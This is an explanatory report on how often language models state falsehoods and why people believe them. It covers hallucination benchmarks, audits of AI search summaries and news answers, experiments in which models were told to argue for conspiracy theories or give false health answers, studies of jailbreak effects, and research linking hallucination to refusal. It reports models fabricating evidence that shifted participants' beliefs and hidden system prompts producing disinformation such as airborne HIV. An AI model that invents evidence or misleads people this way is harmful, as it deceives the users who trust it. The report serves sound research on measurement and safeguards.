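The first two figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), for Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, and the third follows from them. Out of every 100 questions the model got 79 right, so a net score of 67 means that it got 12 wrong. It answered the other 9 partially or not at all. The hallucination rate ignores the 79 right answers and divides the 12 wrong ones by the remaining 21, which gives 57%. (The published figures are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

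Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the test, at about 4%. This means that when they didn't answer a question correctly, they gave a wrong answer only about once in 25 times. But they must have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, because three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores. The lowest of those three scores is 64, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat it if its accuracy were much above 65%.

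If one of the Gemini models had an accuracy of 60%, it would answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and one or two incorrectly, and would leave about 38 unanswered or partly answered. Excluding partial answers, fewer than 3% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2 (12 out of 91).

Accuracy measures how much a model knows without looking anything up, and the hallucination rate shows what to expect when it doesn't know. The net score combines the two and assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which is more reasonable for trivia than for questions about medication. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score 43 and the imagined Gemini model 55. None of the three measures gives the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is probably what most users want to know.

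A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis at one point recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36 when the test launched.

That was possible because only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. The next table shows the most accurate model at each date. The shares of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates after the first row, are calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

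| Date | Test version | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | just above 0 | 64% |
| April 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Autumn 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by more than two thirds in 13 months, while the hallucination rate rose, fell, and ended not far below where it started. The two can move differently because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model can't answer, and there are fewer of these as the model learns more. If a model learns the answers to questions it used to decline, its hallucination rate rises even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

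The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses version 1.1 of the test. For that version, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removed those that had become too easy, and corrected some faulty ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version, so recent progress is probably larger than the table shows.

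The Fable scores are also labeled "fallback", which means a second model may supply some of the answers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its broader set of tests on the earlier Fable 5.

The 12% figure for Fable 5.2 is not the chance that it is wrong in an ordinary conversation. Artificial Analysis picks questions that leading models find hard, which raises the figure. It also tells models to abstain when unsure, an instruction most users never give, and this lowers the figure.

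### Search summaries

Many people now use language models connected to a search engine, and search clearly helps on short factual questions. In Kalai and colleagues' scoring experiment, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the SimpleQA questions right. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, do better on the same questions. Search Engine Land reports that when the AI company Oumi tested them for the *New York Times*, they were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

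Oumi and two academic teams have measured whether the cited pages support what the summaries state. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes Oumi's test in detail. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. All three used an AI model to compare each statement with its sources, and checked a sample by hand.

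| Study | Overviews checked | Collected | Statements without support in the cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1,609, on SimpleQA questions | Early 2026 | 33% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | 7,491, on trending searches | March–April 2026 | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474, on health questions | September 2026 | 43% of those with a checkable citation |

Rates for one product in one year differ fourfold, which is a good reason to distrust any single rate. Some of the difference comes from what each team counted as support. Oumi compared statements only with the passages that Google's links highlight, so it would count a fact from further down the same page as unsupported. The other two teams used the whole page.

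The questions also differed. Half of the trending searches were about sport and most were a few words long, while the health questions averaged 44 words. The health topic can't explain the gap by itself, because Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found support for 95% of the health claims in their sample, though it included only 74 health overviews. The 43% is also uncertain, because the classifier Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than their human coders. After they corrected for this, the plausible range was 31% to 55%.

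An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 2.7% of claims were contradicted by a cited page, 7.0% weren't mentioned on any cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. In one of the contradicted claims, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit. The team didn't collect social-media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%.

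More accurate answers aren't always better supported either. On 158 questions that Oumi compared before and after the Gemini upgrade, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported also fell, from 52% to 38%. In the health study, accuracy had no relation to support, and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. Support rates therefore indicate how much the links will help a user check an answer, but are a weak guide to whether it is true.

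Agnoli and colleagues judged the truth of the overviews by criteria that physicians had written for each question. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria, and in a separate sample its grades agreed with physicians' grades slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. A general check found no factual errors in 93.4% of the overviews. But for 2,065 questions the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check, so a vague question to the grader evidently makes the overviews look more accurate than they are.

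### News and false claims

Two long-running projects test assistants on current affairs, where training data goes out of date quickly. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, judged the answers.

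The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They marked answers down for poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact as well as for factual errors, so this figure isn't an error rate. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. According to the EBU's press release (2025), Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

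The EBU published the study in October 2025 and was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures thus describe assistants that are now more than a year old and that had already improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, instead asks chatbots about false claims that are already circulating. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to a summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of questions on which they neither repeated the claim nor declined therefore rose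 too, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near doubling across all questions.

The audits are also small, with around ten false claims in each round, and the results vary widely between rounds. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate, including refusals, of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. Chatbots are unlikely to improve that much in a month, so the choice of claims probably matters a lot. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. The newest edition, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), covers the same 11, but only registered readers can see the results.

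A more recent joint test with the American broadcaster NPR, in July 2026, is easier to interpret. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

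The rest includes answers that NPR called muddled. Meta AI, for example, presented a fabricated magazine report as real and expressed doubts only in the sixth paragraph. NPR counted that as a failure, and Google complained that many "failed" responses had offered useful context and links. Reasonable people could score such answers differently, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph will be misinformed.

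NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. The chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries did so more often than the search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared.

### What the tests miss

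AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test one fact at a time, but people often ask for explanations and reports, and errors add up over a long answer. The AI Overviews that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery studied contained about 13 claims each. The cited pages supported 89% of all claims, but only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim. If the unsupported claims had been scattered at random, only about 22% of the overviews would have been fully supported, so the unsupported claims must cluster in some answers. A per-claim rate therefore gives little idea of how many pages of a twenty-page report a reader can trust.

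Some newer tests cover longer work. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 120 legal tasks in which models draft whole documents, and a draft gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. This rule is sensible for legal briefs because one invented case can discredit the whole brief.

Omissions are harder to count. In the health study, 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions and 11% were for stated errors. None of the hallucination rates above would count an answer that describes a drug correctly but omits its most dangerous interaction. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can also get the facts right and still lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy by misjudging context.

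Most of this evidence is in English. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), NewsGuard's audit in seven languages, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures, and more false claims in Spanish than in English. These are among the most widely written languages. Kalai and colleagues' birthday argument implies more errors in languages with much less text online, because more facts will appear only once in the training data or not at all.

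## False content on request, with and without a jailbreak

Most audits of chatbots test whether they correct a falsehood when asked about it. Chatbots often do well on these tests. The six that NPR questioned about foreign propaganda debunked it about three quarters of the time. They do much worse when someone instructs them to argue for the falsehood. In a 2026 experiment, three of four leading models, none of them jailbroken, argued for conspiracy theories in at least 88% of the conversations where researchers told them to.

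### Why safety training leaves gaps

Developers train models to follow instructions but to refuse some of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Wei and colleagues that traces successful jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Objectives compete because training rewards the model both for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests. When a request brings these aims into conflict, the model doesn't always refuse. Generalization is mismatched because a model gets its abilities from a large amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand and carry out many requests that are unlike the ones it learned to refuse.

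Developers may not want a model to refuse requests for false content. An essay arguing that the Moon landing was faked is harmless in a debating club and useful to a teacher whose pupils have to refute it, but the same text could do harm if someone presented it as sincere to a reader who doesn't know better. Training a model to refuse every such request would frustrate many people with honest purposes, so for a lot of false content there is little or no refusal for a jailbreak to bypass.

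Models also comply with illogical requests. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of medical misinformation, describes a tendency to put helpfulness ahead of critical reasoning in these cases, even when the model has the knowledge to identify the information as wrong.

### An experiment with conspiracy theories

The most informative study of requested falsehoods is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could take part. They then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again. A typical participant sent four or five messages. An automated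 fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained so that it almost never refused. The second and third used the standard GPT-4o, but in the third the instructions limited the model to accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, participants talked to one of four newer models with their usual safeguards. The instructions expressly allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

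The table leaves out GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, because it mostly didn't do what the researchers asked.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
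| GPT-4o, true claims only | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without safeguards, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting it, and the small difference between the two effects could be chance. But large shifts were more common when it argued against the theory, with 16% of participants moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. When arguing for a theory, the model persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, but fewer that it was true.

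One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after a conversation in which the standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims. This case is extreme, but the average participant's confidence moved in the same directions.

The newer models shifted people's views further than GPT-4o did, in both directions. Greater persuasive skill isn't the only possible explanation, because the newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o and their participants were younger. The models with the highest rates of false claims weren't the most persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was about half that of Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, and its average effect was at least as large as theirs.

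### Misleading with true claims

Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and made little difference to how well it argued against the theories. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. Often it started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points.

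When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context, the misleading emphasis that makes OWASP's category hard to apply. Even in the first two experiments, where the model was free to lie, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. That is close to the overall average, so outright fabrication was evidently not essential.

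Costello and colleagues offer the instruction as a proof of concept, and they label this experiment exploratory because they didn't preregister it separately. They also changed two things at once, adding the demand for truth and removing the permission to invent evidence. A propagandist who writes the model's instructions will not include such a demand, so it only helps if the developer builds it in.

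GPT-5.2 behaved as though OpenAI had done something similar. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, refused outright in 15.6%, and complied in 21.4%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The participants it was told to persuade ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

The fourth experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* shows that one developer's safeguards were very effective against this kind of request, while those of three others had very little effect. The first version of the paper covered only the three GPT-4o experiments, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that commercial safeguards do nothing against such requests.

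### How far the effects reach

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the model might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second, they ended 3.2 points below.

These corrections had advantages that real ones rarely have. They came within minutes, the correcting model could see the whole earlier conversation, and the researchers had just disclosed that the first model might have used false information. Outside an experiment, the person who wrote the instructions has no reason to disclose this. Because the researchers corrected every participant, the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected belief would have lasted.

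In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social-media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Willingness to post in favor of the theory rose by less than 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it, and by 4 points when Gemini did. None of these three increases was statistically clear.

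So people came to believe the theories more without becoming much more willing to say so in public. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, perhaps because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If this also holds for real posts, counting false posts will underestimate how many people a chatbot has misled.

Participants who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more in either direction, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views, age and religiosity were not reliably associated with the size of the change. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. This may be partly because everyone had picked a theory they found somewhat plausible, so the debunking model had to contradict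 them.

The participants were all undecided, which also limits the results, because someone who firmly rejects a theory may be much harder to persuade. There was no control group that talked about something unrelated, although earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change in such groups. The gap of about 25 points between the two instructions doesn't depend on having a control group.

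### How much a jailbreak adds

GPT-4o complied equally often with and without its safeguards. The two versions differed by 1.7 points in how much they raised belief (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9), so the true difference could be zero and is unlikely to be much above 4 points. Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for each version separately, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment, but a large advantage from removing the safeguards would probably still have shown up.

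The obvious explanation is that GPT-4o's safeguards weren't blocking these requests to begin with, so the jailbreak had no refusals to remove. This doesn't show that jailbreaks matter little for misinformation in general. The study didn't test a jailbroken GPT-5.2, which might have persuaded people as well as the other three models did, producing a rise of roughly 16 to 23 points instead of a fall of 14.

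A propagandist would hardly need to try it, however, when Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied about nine times out of ten. One developer's refusals protect the users of that developer's model, but they don't stop a determined person from getting the content elsewhere. (Newer models have since replaced all four, and their safeguards may well differ.)

### Chatbots instructed to give false health answers

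Health questions are a harder test of safeguards because the danger of a false answer is more obvious. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions incorrectly. They asked each model ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers contained disinformation.

| Model | False answers out of 20 |
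|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 |

The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility. The study appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

The researchers put these instructions in the system prompt, which users normally can't see. A patient who asked one of these chatbots about antibiotics would have no sign that its operator had ordered a false answer. The patient would experience the answer much like a hallucination, even though the operator, who isn't in the conversation, intended it to be false.

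The team also found that it could create similar chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT. According to RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*, an article in a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, publicly available chatbots in the store gave health disinformation 97% of the time. The team had searched for chatbots that seemed to do this, so the figure is not an estimate for the store as a whole.

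Much of the same team later tested six consumer products as an ordinary user would encounter them, using 90 prompts on six health topics over four days in November 2025 (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses, especially when the request was indirect, as one would expect if refusals cover only the more obvious cases.

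ChatGPT's clean record doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-4o, because both the models and the means of access had changed. A consumer product often has extra filters, and its users can't write the system prompt.

Another comparison suggests that resistance depends on the subject. Claude produced no health disinformation in the November 2025 test, but Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 97% of Costello and colleagues' instructions to promote conspiracy theories. Access differed here too, so the comparison is loose. Still, it would be a mistake to call a model resistant or vulnerable to requests for false content without naming the subject and the kind of access.

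Repeated attempts can also get models to produce false content. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, researchers tried up to four times in a row to obtain medical disinformation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the disinformation the researchers requested. The most resistant model in the study, a version of GPT-4o used through Microsoft's Copilot, did not produce disinformation in 15 of 50 cases. Stopping after one attempt would probably have made all the models look safer.

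### Whether jailbroken answers are less accurate

Some people jailbreak a model to get a true answer that it refuses to give, such as how much of a drug is safe to take. If jailbreaking makes the answers less accurate, these users will be misinformed even though no one intended it.

The accuracy of jailbroken answers is hard to measure, because checking something like a recipe for a weapon is difficult and dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then applied eight jailbreaks and scored the answers. Accuracy consistently fell, by as much as 92% in mathematics, a loss they called the jailbreak tax.

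Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost on average 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Weaker models lost more partly because they couldn't make sense of the more elaborate attacks. Under the strongest attack in the study, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy.

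The losses also depended on the task. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on one that mainly required recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, performance fell by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

These figures probably understate how much accuracy an ordinary user would lose. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score for each jailbreak, because they wanted to know what a skilled attacker could get. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a jailbreak increases hallucination in free text, since they give a model no chance to invent a reference or a dosage.

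Costello and colleagues' experiments offer a little evidence on that point. When GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory, 4.5% of the standard model's claims were false, compared with 11.8% for the version without safeguards. The facts almost always supported the model's position, so it rarely needed false claims to make its case, but its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The version without safeguards may have done so more often even if its knowledge was no worse.

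Jailbreaking is becoming a minor source of accidental error in capable models. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any loss of capability from a jailbreak as a safeguard. Someone who wants a false article won't mind that loss anyway, as long as the article is convincing.

### Whether hallucination and jailbreaks have a common cause

A model that hallucinates and a model that gives in to a jailbreak both answer when they should have declined. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *H-Neurons* that both failures come from over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. A model that makes up a date is meeting the user's expectation of an answer, much as a jailbroken model is carrying out a harmful request. If this is right, a single remedy might reduce both failures.

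Their evidence comes from inside six models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They looked at neurons, the small units in a network that each output a single number. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was producing the words of the answer:

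contribution of neuron j = ‖h(j)‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the vector that the neuron's layer outputs at a given word, h(j) is the part that comes from neuron j, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Gao and colleagues then fitted a classifier that used these contributions to predict whether an answer was a hallucination. A penalty on complexity made the classifier ignore nearly all the neurons. They used the name "H-neurons" for the ones that counted towards hallucination, which made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, and in some models only about one in 100,000.

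The classifiers worked fairly well. On trivia questions, with equal numbers of true and false answers, they were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. Most also did well on questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap", but the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

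To connect these neurons with jailbreaks, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled). They then ran four tests:

- whether the model accepted a false premise in a question
- whether it adopted false information from a text it was given
- whether it dropped a correct answer when the user expressed doubt
- whether it answered forbidden questions combined with a jailbreak

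Compliance generally rose on all four as the activity increased. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the multiplier, raising it from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 7 to 9 points. The rise wasn't always steady, and on the jailbreak test some models became less compliant at intermediate settings.

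This suggests a common cause but falls well short of showing one. Tripling the activity of some neurons may simply disrupt a model, and its refusals might be among the first behaviors to degrade. A comparison with amplifying random neurons would help rule this out, but Gao and colleagues describe one for detection and not for the four compliance tests. The second test is also an odd measure of a fault, because many applications need a model to follow the documents it receives even when they conflict with its training data.

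Gao and colleagues found that H-neurons also predict hallucinations in models that have only been pretrained. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that hallucination begins in pretraining. The finding fits the idea of over-compliance less well, since a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions reliably, let alone to refuse them.

### What the replication tested

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., September 2026) repeated part of the earlier work, using two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. It confirmed that a few neurons can help detect hallucinations. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer higher for hallucination than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance. Gemma's classifier reached 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only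 0.63 on a set of questions from web searches.

Switching the neurons off had small effects. The last column gives the results for random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, unchanged | H-neurons off | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues regard the falls of 2.4 and 0.9 points as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because both are statistically significant and the random neurons didn't reproduce them. The table supports a more cautious reading. On trivia, the random neurons produced a fall more than half as large. On biomedical questions, they raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the H-neurons lowered it.

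The drop in accuracy is also puzzling, because switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should make a model more accurate, if it changes accuracy at all. The scoring may have counted refusals as wrong answers. Accuracy would then fall if the model answered "I don't know" more often, even though that would be an improvement. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

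The replication also found no unique set of hallucination neurons. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, a classifier that has to use as few neurons as possible will keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. The selection changed when the researchers resampled the data, and no neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions. The signal seems more likely to be spread over many related neurons, with each run of the method selecting a few of them.

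Cavus and colleagues tested only question answering. They didn't use jailbreaks or harmful requests, or repeat the tests with false premises or doubtful users. Their replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes the link between hallucination and jailbreaks, but it indirectly weakens the case for that link by casting doubt on how special the neurons are.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, also left out jailbreaks. They trained classifiers in six fields and tested each one in the other five. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a field to 0.563 across fields, and they concluded that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons. But their fields included moral judgement, the tone of financial news and the detection of insecure code, where wrong answers would not usually be called hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues used only factual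 questions and found that classifiers trained on one set of questions also worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.87.

### Evidence that points the other way

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more truthful made it worse at refusing harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect if over-compliance caused both failures. They identified a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that corresponded to hallucination, and steered the model away from it with increasing strength. The table shows the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and how often it complied with harmful requests from two standard collections.

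| Strength of the push towards truth | Correct on TruthfulQA | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two established methods for making models more truthful had a similar side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues trace it to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Some heads carried information about both hallucination and refusal, so changing them to reduce hallucination also disrupted refusal.

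Mahmoud and colleagues' definition of truthfulness may explain part of the conflict with *H-Neurons*. They count it against a model if it unnecessarily withholds accurate information, so making a model more truthful may partly mean making it more willing to answer, which would weaken refusals. Gao and colleagues focused on false answers that a model should have withheld. Both teams could then be right that hallucination and refusal overlap inside a model, even though reducing hallucination has no fixed effect on refusal.

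*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025) makes a more abstract version of the common-cause claim. It describes both failures as optimization problems, with jailbreaks operating on the words of the input and hallucinations on the model's attention, and it reports that defences against one can help against the other. This overlap would be useful if it held widely, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that it doesn't hold for every defence. The shared mathematics is weaker evidence for a common cause, because one can describe almost any way of changing a model's output as an optimization problem.

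A general pressure to give people an answer may still contribute to both failures, but requested misinformation often has a simpler explanation. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations with its safeguards in place, and removing them didn't raise that figure. It seems the model had never learned to refuse these requests, rather than that its refusals had failed.

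## Why readers believe false output

Most false output does harm only if somebody believes it. That happens more easily when there is a large gap between a reader's confidence in an answer and the chance that the answer is right. A reader who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 percentage points.

Closing this gap on average isn't enough. A reader who felt 60% sure of every one of those answers would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which ones to throw out. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well a reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

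### Cues that used to cost something

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't judge the answer by its content alone. They rely on cues such as its fluency, detail, length, citations and expert tone. These cues are reasonable when a person wrote the text. Someone who knows nothing about pacemakers will struggle to write four smooth paragraphs about them without reading up first, and an exact date usually means the writer looked it up. Liars could always fake such details, but faking them well took effort.

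Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide some evidence of how hard people find this. In one of their four experiments, participants tried to talk others into an assigned answer to a reasoning question. They succeeded 65% of the time when the answer was true and 33% when it was false. When they had to argue for a false answer that they themselves had rejected, they succeeded only 26% of the time. GPT-5, in the same role, succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. (The difference between people and GPT-5 in how much the truth helped could be chance.)

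A language model can supply all these cues as easily for a false answer as for a true one. As the birthday example showed, it has learned to write like people who know the answer. When it invents a court case, it includes two parties, a court and a year, because real citations have them. Specific detail used to be one of the better signs that a writer had checked the facts, but it is now a weak one.

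### How much a hedge reveals

An expression of doubt ought to be the most useful cue, since at least some models have an internal signal of whether an answer is likely to be correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models express doubt without being asked. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two of Google's Gemma models.

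Each question had a complete form, such as which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and an incomplete form, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply to the incomplete form is to ask which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Among the questions they answered, their error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete forms to 52.0% on the incomplete ones.

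Two of the researchers then coded the wording of the answers. An answer counted as hedged if it contained a phrase such as "I think" or "might".

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Wrong answers | 24.7% | 75.3% |

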